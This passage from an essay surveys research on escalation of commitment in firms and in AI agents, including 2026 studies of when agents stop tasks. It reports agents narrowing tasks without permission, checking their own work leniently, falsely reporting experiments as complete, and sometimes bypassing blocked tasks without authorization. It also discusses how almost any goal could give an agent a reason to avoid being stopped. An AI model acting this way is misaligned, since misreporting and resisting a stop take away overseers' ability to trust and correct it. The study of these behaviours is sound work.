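A new manager has a reason to close even projects that deserve more time, because he can blame early losses on his predecessor and take credit for any recovery. A principal who replaces the agent may therefore be exchanging a bias toward continuing projects for a bias toward ending them.

If people who merely agreed with the first decision reinvest as much as those who made it, handing the project to a deputy who always backed it will change little. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt directly tested replacing the decision-maker in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (2022), and FORRT classes the outcome as mixed. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) studied the question in a working organization instead of with students. They found conditional support for giving the later decision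 to someone who had not made the first one. Reducing the risk that failure posed to the decision-maker did not help there.

Expecting a successor can be enough to make an agent report problems. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives inside the Firm*, studied a bank that routinely moved its loan officers to new borrowers. As the date of a move approached, officers reported more bad news, and their reports became more accurate. Admitting a problem hurt an officer's career less than having a successor discover it. The bank's policy set the timing of moves, so the change in reporting cannot simply reflect borrowers getting worse. The change suggests that officers had known about the problems earlier and kept quiet to protect their reputations.

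A less predictable handover can have the opposite effect. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied a bank that monitored loans more closely, or reassigned them, once an officer had rated the borrower as risky. Officers became reluctant to give that rating. Unlike officers in the first bank, who would lose the borrower whatever they reported, these officers could keep the borrower by reporting nothing.

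Setting a standard in advance also seems to help, though most of the evidence comes from the laboratory. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people reinvested less if they had set a minimum target beforehand and knew that missing it would mean a change of course. They also reinvested less if a bad result was less threatening to them, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out.

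A target works only if people can tell whether they have met it. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people make repeated decisions about how much to spend on marketing a software product. All of them eventually received bad results. Those whose earlier feedback had been ambiguous then increased their spending, while those whose earlier feedback had been clear did not. The increase may be partly reasonable, because someone whose results have varied widely has less reason to trust the latest one. A principal who wants a project to stop on time should still define success before the work begins.

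The evidence for staged funding is weaker. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined 794 companies and found that investors checked in more often on those that had few physical assets and spent heavily on research. Such companies are hard to judge from outside and leave little to sell if they fail, so the investors evidently valued the chance to stop. But the study did not compare staged funding with paying the same money all at once, and the investors Guler studied also funded companies in stages. Each new round gives investors a chance to stop, but the same partners, with the same loyalties, still make the decision.

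### Good projects stopped too early

Evidence of premature stopping has the same hindsight problem. Even a principal who stops at the right time abandons some good projects, so a list of great ideas that were abandoned doesn't prove that people stop too early, just as a list of expensive failures doesn't prove that they continue too long.

Chip Heath's *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) avoids this problem by giving people decisions with stated future costs and benefits. People tended to set a mental budget for a project and quit when they had used it up, even when the next investment was clearly worth making. They spent too much mainly when they had set no budget or when the costs were hard to track. So past spending can make people quit too early or continue too long, and a deadline that prevents one error may cause the other. Unlike a sliding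 deadline, a budget set in advance doesn't adjust for good news along the way.

Companies can also have a private interest in stopping. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, found that after one company bought another, the buyer was less likely to continue developing a drug that would have competed with something it already sold. They estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample served to eliminate a future competitor. Stopping may have been profitable for the buyer, but patients lost a possible treatment. A small company with a low stopping belief may therefore continue developing some drugs that a large company would have ended for reasons unrelated to their quality.

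Research funders who review work too often may stop it too early. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of accomplished American biologists. The private Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded one group for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and let the scientists change direction. The other group relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which have shorter review cycles and are less forgiving of failure. The first group produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, but also more papers that hardly anyone cited. Azoulay and colleagues matched the scientists on their earlier records, but the institute may still have picked people with more promise, and it gave them more freedom as well as more time. If the extra time explains much of the difference, a funder who stopped each line of work at the first disappointing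 review would have avoided many of the flops but lost some of the best results.

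## Controlled tests of whether AI agents stop in time

An AI agent may keep working on a failing task because it overestimates its chance of success, in which case it needs training or an outside assessor. It may also report correctly that the work is going nowhere but continue because its judgment doesn't affect its next step. That agent needs a rule that stops the work based on those reports. Or it may judge its chances correctly and act on that judgment but still be biased toward continuing, which the deadline in the cutoff rule is meant to address.

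### The investment task, given to a language model

Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials of four versions of Staw's investment task on o4-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model from April 2025. In the version closest to the original, the model gave a failing division $4.65 million of the available $20 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. It gave about $14 million to a division that had recovered.

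Responsibility made the model give slightly less money to a failing division, the opposite of Staw's result. The prompt had warned the model that its job depended on sound judgment, which may explain the difference. The task is also famous, so the model may have recognized it.

In 500 trials as an adviser, the model never supported an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division. The other results from the adviser version are hard to interpret because the paper does not consistently separate support for the executive's plan from support for reinvesting.

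In another version, two instances of the model discussed a failing division over three rounds of messages. Pairs of equals escalated in 249 of 251 trials, or 99.2 percent. When one instance made the decision and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2 percent. The paper doesn't define escalation for this version, and some of its figures conflict. It gives the average share for one division as 46.2 percent in hierarchies and 99.2 percent among equals, which would average about 73 percent, but it reports an overall average of 48.7 percent. The result would be an important warning about teams of agents if it held up, but someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

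The last version asked the model to play a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. He was getting divorced, had a child's college tuition to pay, feared for his job and held stock options tied to that division. On average, the model gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget.

This shows that o4-mini can escalate when it plays someone with strong reasons to do so. It doesn't show a sunk-cost error, because the stock options gave the character a financial interest in funding the division. It also doesn't show which pressure mattered, since every trial included all of them. A developer could still take it as a reason not to give an agent a role with a personal stake in the project.

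### A history of dead ends

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, observed what agents did next instead of asking them to divide a budget. Each agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of invented documents. One chain of documents led to the answer and another to a dead end. Before the agent started, they inserted a record of zero, two, five or ten searches along the dead-end chain, written as if the agent had made them. The agent could then take 12 actions of its own.

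A long search history might distract an agent regardless of its content, so Xiao and Yu compared a history of ten dead-end searches with one of ten neutral searches of about the same length. They counted an agent as having switched if at least one later search returned mostly documents from the productive chain. With no history, every model switched every time.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Drop, in points |
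|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, was not tested because its safety filter blocks invented histories. The effect is large only for Qwen3-Next, whose switching rate had already fallen sharply after two dead-end searches. Opus 5 was more affected than the smaller Claude models, so the effect does not simply shrink as models improve.

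If the agents were justifying their own past choices, as Staw thought his students were, they should have switched less often when the prompt described the earlier work as theirs. Xiao and Yu found no such difference in any of the ten models. Qwen3-Next even switched 8 points less often when the prompt attributed the work to another assistant, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

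The drop in switching may not reflect sunk costs at all. The researchers prompted agents to continue from where they had left off, which for agents with a dead-end history meant continuing an unproductive search. Agents that answered without searching again also counted as not switching. In an exploratory version, the agents did their own searching, and the researchers rigged only the first five result pages. Opus 5 got past the rigged pages in 199 of 200 trials and then switched in 85 percent of those trials. Qwen3-Next usually answered before getting past them, but it switched in 24 of the 25 trials where it continued.

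*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. Its twelve conditions varied the label, the subject matter and the persona in the prompt, with 160 trials in each. The effect was zero in nine conditions and under two percentage points in the other three. The studies used different tasks as well as different models. A model that correctly answers a question about past spending may still follow a record of earlier searches when it chooses where to look next. If so, a principal could reduce the misdirected search by restarting the agent without that record.

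### Can agents tell that they will fail?

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict that a task will exceed its budget. They recorded five models solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for facts, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each recording, one step at a time, to the model that produced it. At each step, the model had to estimate how much more of the budget the task would use or declare that the task could not be finished within the budget.

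The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings could save money if the principal ended each run as soon as the model declared it impossible. Her errors would be false aborts, which end runs that would have succeeded, and false continues, which let runs go on that will fail. The table shows what this rule would have done in the recorded runs. Tokens are the fragments of text that developers count to measure a model's work.

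| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False aborts per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The rule would have let failing runs continue far more often than it stopped runs that would have succeeded, since about half of the failed runs would have gone on to the end. It would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

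Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost 1 unit each and 40 of them fail. Halving the spending on failed runs saves 20 units. If the rule also loses three successes, it is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than about 6.7 units. That may be true of routine software repairs, but a research breakthrough could be worth the cost of thousands of runs.

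Frequent checks also raise the risk of stopping a good run. If errors were independent, 100 checks, each with a 2.2 percent chance of a false abort, would end 89 percent of good runs. Real errors probably cluster in the same runs, but the principal of a long project should still require more than one prediction of failure before she stops it.

Lin and colleagues used recorded runs to calculate the savings, without stopping any live agent, and did not count the tokens needed to ask for forecasts. Their models predicted only whether a task would fit its budget, but a project can exceed its budget and still be worthwhile if the principal is willing to pay more.

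Models are also slow to give up on problems they cannot solve. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on puzzles that required combining a set of numbers to reach a target. Under ordinary instructions, the models gave up in fewer than 1 percent of cases, even on puzzles they usually got wrong. When the prompt encouraged them to give up, some did so more often, but gpt-oss-120b still never did. With that encouragement, Qwen3-32B answered when it should have given up in 20 percent of cases, and gave up when it should have answered in 3.4 percent.

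*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Some of its planning tasks had no solution, and the systems recognized this in only 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in 1 of 1,440 attempts.

One cause, according to Guan and colleagues, is the usual way of training reasoning models, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of defeat. A model then loses nothing by trying, however small its chance, so its stopping belief (the chance of success below which it gives up) is in effect zero. Guan and colleagues took away a point for a wrong answer, which makes an attempt worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50 percent. They also turned failed attempts into training examples of giving up. After this training, the share of failures that were wrong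 answers rather than admissions of defeat fell from 65.5 to 7.0 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 78.6 to 1.0 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Judging a source useless and querying it again

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) separately measured what agents think of their results and what they do next. Seven agents answered questions that required two facts, using a search tool and at most eight actions. In some runs the tool returned only paragraphs about unrelated subjects. In others it failed at first and then recovered, so quitting at the first bad result would also have been a mistake. At each step the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the last result was useful, so the question could not influence the run.

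The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most of them kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the question on its own in 1 of 284 cases. When forced to answer at that point, it was right in 114 of the 284.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents kept searching because they expected it to pay off. They asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but other models made different errors. When Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favored answering, it answered at only 32 of 595 decision points. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points.

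This is the clearest evidence that agents can judge correctly without acting on their judgments. It is consistent with the false optimism that Lin and colleagues found, because recognizing a useless paragraph is easier than predicting how a whole run will end. An agent can be good at recognizing useless paragraphs and still never combine those judgments into a decision to stop.

Another possible explanation is that the agents were simply following instructions, since the basic prompt mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor permission to answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt. The small models here are Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

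| Change to the prompt | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Two small models barely changed; Qwen3-8B often answered before seeing any real result |
| A stated limit of 8 actions, with a countdown | The small models mostly waited for the last action |
| A stated limit of 16 actions | They waited for the sixteenth, with about twice as many searches and no more success |
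| A price of 0.05 points per search, against 1 for a correct answer | They still waited for the last action |
| An instruction to answer after five useless results in a row | Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B partly obeyed |
| A running count of useless results | The small models did not stop because of it |

Waiting until the last action to answer is reasonable if searches are free and the tool may recover, but not once each search has a price. Also, only the small models doubled their search time. With a stated limit, Qwen3-32B usually answered around the sixth action. Doubling the limit delayed its answer by one step, though the model made 46 percent more tool calls overall.

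Claude Sonnet 5 did better. Without any help, it answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool was broken, and it became somewhat more likely to stop as failures accumulated. But in 65 cases, five useless results would have triggered an outside rule, and in 29 of those the model used up all its actions.

Putting that rule into the software that runs the agent was the remedy that worked for every model. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate, averaged over working, broken and recovering tools, rose from 50 to 60 percent. Sonnet 5's success rate with a broken tool rose from 40 to 51 percent.

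The rule resembles a sliding deadline, since each useful result restarts the count. It depends on the agent's own judgments, so an agent that wanted to continue could call bad results useful. But the principal may not need those judgments, because a crude check of how many of the question's words appeared in each result worked about as well.

She does need to know roughly how long a good source can keep failing before it works. Zhang and colleagues chose the limit of five for tools that recover after at most three failures. When the tool recovered only after five, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14 points compared with no rule, because of false aborts, in which the agent gave up on a tool that would have recovered. A research project whose first success may take months would be much more prone to false aborts.

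### Stopping late after success, or too early

Agents also keep working after they have succeeded. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved every version of the code that agents wrote while repairing software, and later ran official tests on them that the agents had never seen. In successful runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct repair by step 9 and worked for 10 more steps. GPT-6 Luna typically worked for 6 steps after reaching a correct repair, and over half of its extra steps went into checking.

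These agents kept working after finding a correct repair, but they could not see the official tests and had reason to check their work. This differs from persisting with a failing project in the exponential bandit, where both parties see a success when it comes. The extra work sometimes did harm. In 4 percent of the runs in which GPT-6 Luna found a correct repair, it later broke the repair and submitted a wrong one.

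In other tests, agents stopped too soon. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to collect a set number of valid items, and they often declared the work finished before they had enough. The standard setup never completed a task in some settings, while software that tracked the remaining work raised success to 25–50 percent. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of similar tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and on average models did 21 points better on the tasks they should carry out than on those they should decline.

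### Do any of these agents prefer to continue?

An agent with a stable bias toward continuing, one that stops only when its belief in success is low, should stay too long under many different instructions. That bias would not explain why the agents in these experiments often switch between stopping too late and stopping too early. When the search tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11 percent of questions in its ordinary mode and on 97 percent in its reasoning mode. In reasoning mode it also gave up too soon when the tool would have recovered after two failures, answering 47 percent of those questions before the tool returned any real result.

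Repetition alone is not evidence of a preference either. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let people and models choose which of six potions to brew by trial and error. GPT-5.4, using the same website as the people, chose the same potion again in 84 percent of trials, although its recipes worked only 27 percent of the time. It often repeated recipes that had already failed and could never work, which an agent that wanted success would have no reason to do.

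A direct test would tell the agent the probability that a project is good, the cost of each further step and the value of success, and let it stop without penalty. Varying the probability would show how low it must be for the agent to stop. The experiment that put a price on each search comes closest to this test. The small models kept searching until the last action despite the price, as biased agents might, but they also ignored the evidence when deciding when to stop. Claude Haiku 4.5, facing the same price, answered almost every question, whatever the evidence.

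## AI agents on long research projects, and why they keep going

In the short tests, an agent could do little more than continue, switch or stop. On a research project that lasts for days, it also picks the method, judges its own results and decides what to report. It can therefore persist either by keeping the whole project going or by sticking to one approach within it. An agent that is stuck on one approach can backtrack, which means abandoning that approach and returning to an earlier choice point. In case studies from 2026, agents rarely backtracked, but they often ended the project early with much of the budget unused.

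### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the research question from each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector for changes in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

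Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model since surpassed by newer ones. Each had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for running experiments on rented processors. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, and a few minor findings interested the reviewers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

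At first the agents dropped ideas too quickly. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours. The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then spent the remaining time writing a paper to argue that no such detector could exist.

Many of the early tests were too small to justify these decisions. Suppose an approach has a 50 percent chance of being good, and a small test would detect a good one only 30 percent of the time. If the approach fails the test, its chance of being good falls only to 41 percent. Failing a test that detects a good approach 90 percent of the time would lower it to 9 percent.

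Once the agents had settled on an approach, they would not leave it. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A reviewer that rejects everything can't show which approach is better, and since both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether this reviewer would have accepted a good one. But it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts found most serious, such as hand-picked test data. An outside AI reviewer was more lenient, and both agents gave its praise too much weight.

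The agents could have started helper agents with no memory of the failed work, but they rarely used these helpers to start fresh. The design also required the agents to write a paper and did not let them abstain. That may be why the detector agent wrote up a negative result, but it does not explain why the agent left a seventh approach untried.

Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. When the researchers repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made the opposite mistake and used up its budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left to test the best one at scale. The resulting paper had many of the same faults.

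### Narrowing the task

A larger study suggests that agents often respond to an unmet goal by changing it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a successful one must contain. Nine agents then attempted each follow-up, with no time limit.

To pass, a submission had to meet every condition. None of the 135 met this strict standard, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because the paper did not match the code or described work the agent had never done. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers.

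The researchers read the full records of 64 submissions and found three recurring behaviors:

| Behavior | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Lenient checking of the agent's own work | 58 |
| Too little backtracking | 34 |
| Narrowing the task without permission | 21 |

In one example of lenient checking, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule, then wrote a program that checked for missing results against that same schedule. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete.

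"Too little backtracking" here means an agent saw that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying again. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that did worse than the existing one on all three new materials. After substantial attempts to improve it, the agent stopped and wrote the paper. The audit did not measure how likely another attempt was to work, so it is unclear whether the agent stopped too soon. Either way, the agent had stopped pursuing the objective, so this behavior is closer to under-experimentation than to persistence.

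Narrowing the task is harder for a principal to notice than stopping or continuing. The agent runs fewer experiments or makes an easier comparison, and reports success on the smaller task. A scientist might reasonably narrow a project too, but she would normally tell her funder.

Lee and colleagues found no meaningful link between how long a given agent worked on a paper and how many of the conditions it met. The agents also tended to quit before their submissions were complete, so the researchers had to relaunch them up to five times.

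### Stuck in one method, or hopping between methods

*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on seven machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. The study counted an edit as a change of direction if it altered something basic, such as the type of model or the way of testing it. The two agents, Codex and MLEvolve, used the same language model but different software to organize the work.

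| | Steps that changed direction | Returns to an abandoned approach |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 9% of versions, among the top competitors |
| Codex | 9% | One in all its runs |
| MLEvolve | 58% | None |

Codex works on a single version of its code and keeps no record of alternative branches, while MLEvolve develops several branches at once. MLEvolve's frequent changes brought no net improvement over the next three steps, whereas people's changes brought a slight improvement on average. When people returned to an earlier version, 78 percent of those returns led to a better score than that version had. The comparison is imperfect because people worked for weeks and the agents for 12 hours. The researchers also followed MLEvolve's branches one at a time, which could hide a return made by starting a new branch.

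In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent designed an image-recognition network over about ten weeks and a hundred experiments. Its first change produced about 80 percent of the total gain on the first test set. Later, in a run of 29 experiments, it found only six improvements, averaging 0.17 percentage points. The agent did not recognize that it had exhausted this line of work. The plateau ended after the researchers gave it access to scientific papers and let it change the code more freely.

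Near the end, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on its current design. When a bold experiment failed, it made only small changes for several turns. Its instructions allowed another bold attempt, but it did not try one until someone prompted it.

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe similar plateaus in more than 220 experiments on book recommendations at Amazon. In one system, where an experiment took 9 to 19 hours, they added a second model that stepped in when five experiments had brought little progress. It directed the agent to change the input data instead of the model. Over the next three experiments, the agent's score rose from 5.48 to 5.98 percent, and it eventually reached 6.90 percent, compared with 3.79 percent for a version that engineers had tuned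 by hand. Intervening after three experiments was too soon, because the second model reacted to noise, and waiting for eight wasted computing time. The study had no control group, so running more experiments might have produced some of the gain even without the second model. Chandran and colleagues also credit their agents with abandoning some dead ends.

### How long to stay with an approach

Switching approaches too often can be as harmful as switching too rarely. Suppose a project lasts 24 weeks and each new approach takes three weeks to set up. Half of all approaches are good, and a good one succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per week of testing, as in the running example.

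| Approaches tried | Weeks of testing each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 43% |
| 4 | 3 | 64% |
| 3 | 5 | 68% |
| 2 | 9 | 66% |
| 1 | 21 | 49% |

The agent that keeps switching approaches and the agent that never switches both do badly, while agents that try two to four approaches do nearly equally well. This result depends on the time it takes to set up each approach. If approaches needed no set-up time, an agent that switched every week would succeed 90 percent of the time.

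Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to correct both errors in Station, a simulated research community of six AI agents. They gave the agents the research questions of published papers, withheld the findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered. A supervising agent held the others to their chosen direction for at least 60 of the 300 rounds and rejected almost all early requests to switch. This rule is the opposite of a deadline and resembles the minimum term that suits an agent who wants to stop too soon.

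Every 50 rounds, each agent also had to review its own work from the viewpoint of a human expert. One review prompt lists two common failures: hopping to a new direction after a few failed experiments, and staying stuck on one method while endlessly analyzing why it doesn't work. Under this prompt, the agent must write, save and follow a "pivot policy" for when to change course.

Without the supervisor and the reviews, the share of findings that the agents rediscovered on one task fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent, and the average project length fell from 67.0 rounds to 55.5. Du and Chung removed both features together and ran each version only three times, so it isn't clear which one helped. They also didn't test the pivot policy separately. A minimum term can also keep agents working in a poor direction. One of the original papers' authors rated 24 of the agents' other proposals and gave three-quarters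 of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

### Rewards for finished work, and no way to stop

One proposed cause is training. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers reward coding agents for completing tasks, so the agents keep trying when completion is impossible. This explanation holds only if training gives little reward for admitting failure, agents learn to keep going as a result, and they carry that habit over to open-ended research.

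Good evidence supports the first premise for at least some training. Guan and colleagues, whose experiment the previous section described, made small models give up far more often by penalizing wrong answers. None of the studies here varied a research agent's training, so the second premise is untested. The third is doubtful, because an agent rewarded for finished output gets the reward when it submits something, and could just as well learn to submit early. That would fit the incomplete papers and false claims of finished work in *Into the Unknown*. It fits the two case studies less well, because those agents replaced attractive claims with honest negative results.

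It has been easier to test whether agents keep going because they lack an acceptable way to stop. Chen and colleagues gave eight models software repairs that they could not finish without outside help, for example because they lacked permission to change the files. The agents nearly always found enough evidence to tell that they could not finish, but in 34.0 percent of runs they continued until the budget ran out. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person cut that share to 6.7 percent. Even without the tool, the agents could have ended the task and reported their work as unverified, so the tool probably helped by making clear that not finishing was acceptable.

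The tool had almost no effect on one model, which rarely used it, and it led to a few premature hand-offs. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents don't always switch to a better option when they have one. When they gave agents a working backup for a broken search tool, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched at the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17 percent of questions by its fourth action.

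Being able to end a project is also different from being able to return to an earlier approach. In the architecture project, the software kept a change only if it beat the current best design, and otherwise reversed it. The agent could not develop two designs at once or return to an earlier branch. Any agent would look stubborn under these rules, and Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the rules. After the rules changed, the share of experiments that altered the code, and not just its settings, rose from 5 to 76 percent.

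### Free computing, human habits and memory

AI agents do not pay for their computing, so they have no financial reason to stop, but this is not enough to explain why they keep going. It would explain it only if they wanted success enough to use whatever is free. In that case they should use their whole budget, but the Opus agents left most of theirs unspent.

There is better evidence that agents ignore cost when choosing what to do next. Agents at Amazon treated a 15-hour run on several processors as no more serious than a 30-minute test. This can waste a lot of money without making a project last longer than it should.

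Agents might also have learned human habits from their training text, including a reluctance to admit failure. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute their agent's timidity after bold failures and its reliance on a few well-known papers to the model itself, since their rules required neither. They base this on a single run and did not compare models with different training. The Kaggle results weaken the case for imitation, because people returned to abandoned approaches and agents almost never did. Imitation could still play a part if agents learned from finished papers, which usually leave out the dead ends.

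Another possibility is that the agent's context, the text it can see as it works, fills up with the failing approach. In the earlier search tests, a record of dead-end searches made agents less likely to switch, though the effect was large in only one model. The two case studies offer a rough comparison. A software fault wiped the context 14 times in the detector project and five times in the persona project, and both agents failed in the same ways. But after each reset the agent reread its own project files, which put the old approach back into its context.

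Forgetting causes trouble too. One Amazon agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions said this had failed and it should not try again. An agent may forget its past failures while remembering its current approach too well. Giving a new agent only a list of the failed approaches would help separate the two effects.

### Losing track of time and money

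Agents often misjudge how much they can do with their remaining time and budget. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents learned how long research takes from human writing, although an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. That would explain why the agents finished early even though they could check the time and their spending at any moment, and often did.

Errors in both directions also appear in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tested whether agents could turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools. Many agents ran out of their 5 million tokens. Some did much better when the researchers let them exceed this limit, but for most agents the main shortfall remained. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, once handed in a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

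Poor tracking can explain why a project ends too early or runs out of money. It explains less well why an agent sticks to a bad approach, since an agent that thinks time is short may still have time for one small test of an alternative.

### Does almost any goal favor continuing?

An agent can usually do more toward its goal while it is running than after someone has stopped it. Almost any goal therefore gives it a reason to avoid being stopped, even if nobody trained it to value its own survival.

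The argument assumes that the agent chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, that it still has something to gain, and that the goal gives no weight to the resources continuing would use or to whether the principal wants to stop. The last assumption matters most, because an agent that weighs the resources another week would use will stop once success becomes unlikely enough. An agent whose goal is to find out whether something works may also stop once it has reliable evidence that it doesn't.

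The argument also fits the case studies poorly. An agent that wanted success above all would keep the project going but drop a failing approach, and the agents in these studies tended to do the reverse. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent running on qwen3.7-max worked for about 65 seconds, wrote down a hypothesis without running any experiments, then announced that it was stopping and waited for instructions.

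Some evidence points the other way. In the blocked repair tasks, a few agents tried to get around the obstacle in unauthorized ways, even after they had seen enough to know they needed help. This happened in 3.9 percent of runs when the agents could not hand the problem over and 0.7 percent when they could, so for most of them the urge to finish was not very strong. The incentive could matter more for an agent that pursued one goal consistently over a long time, which these agents did not.

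### Which causes are preferences

The remedy depends on whether the agent prefers to continue, makes a mistake or has no better option. Some causes can fall under more than one heading:

| Cause | What it amounts to | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards finished output | A preference for continuing or for submitting early, depending on the reward | Reward honest stopping; limit the agent's discretion |
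| No way to stop or go back | A flaw in the set-up | Accept "no result" as an outcome; save earlier branches |
| Computing paid for by someone else | A preference if the agent weighs costs; otherwise a cost missing from its decision | Charge the agent, or enforce a spending limit |
| Habits learned from text | An error, or a preference for safe and familiar work | Have an outsider prompt a change of direction |
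| A context full of the failing approach | An error | Restart with a short list of what has failed |
| Poor tracking of time and money | An error | Set dates for reviewing progress and changing course |
| A goal that makes being stopped costly | A preference | Keep control of the decision to stop |

The strongest evidence is that agents keep going because of flaws in the set-up. Codex and MLEvolve ran on the same model, but one changed direction more than six times as often as the other. A fixed preference in the model would not produce that difference. Yan and colleagues then gave Codex a planning prompt based on human practice, and its scores improved in five of the seven contests and got worse in none.

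Agents also seem to misdiagnose failures often. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, argue that an agent that writes a single explanation for a failed experiment tends either to tinker with details or to start over and lose useful work. Their system, SAGE, produces three to five explanations and has a separate critic rank them. A fixed rule then determines whether to refine the method, redesign the experiment or drop the hypothesis. SAGE produced measured results on 11 of 12 topics, compared with 5 for a system using a single explanation. SAGE also had a separate procedure for repairing code that produced no measurements, so better diagnosis may account for only part of the gain.

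A principal who misidentifies the cause may choose a remedy that makes the problem worse. A deadline doesn't help with an agent that quits after a minute, and a minimum term makes a stuck agent keep going. She can get some evidence about the cause with little effort by running the same model with a way to abstain, saved branches and a reminder of the remaining budget. If it still continues when its own estimate of success is very low, she has better grounds for treating it as biased toward continuing.

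## Which assumptions hold when the agent is an AI system

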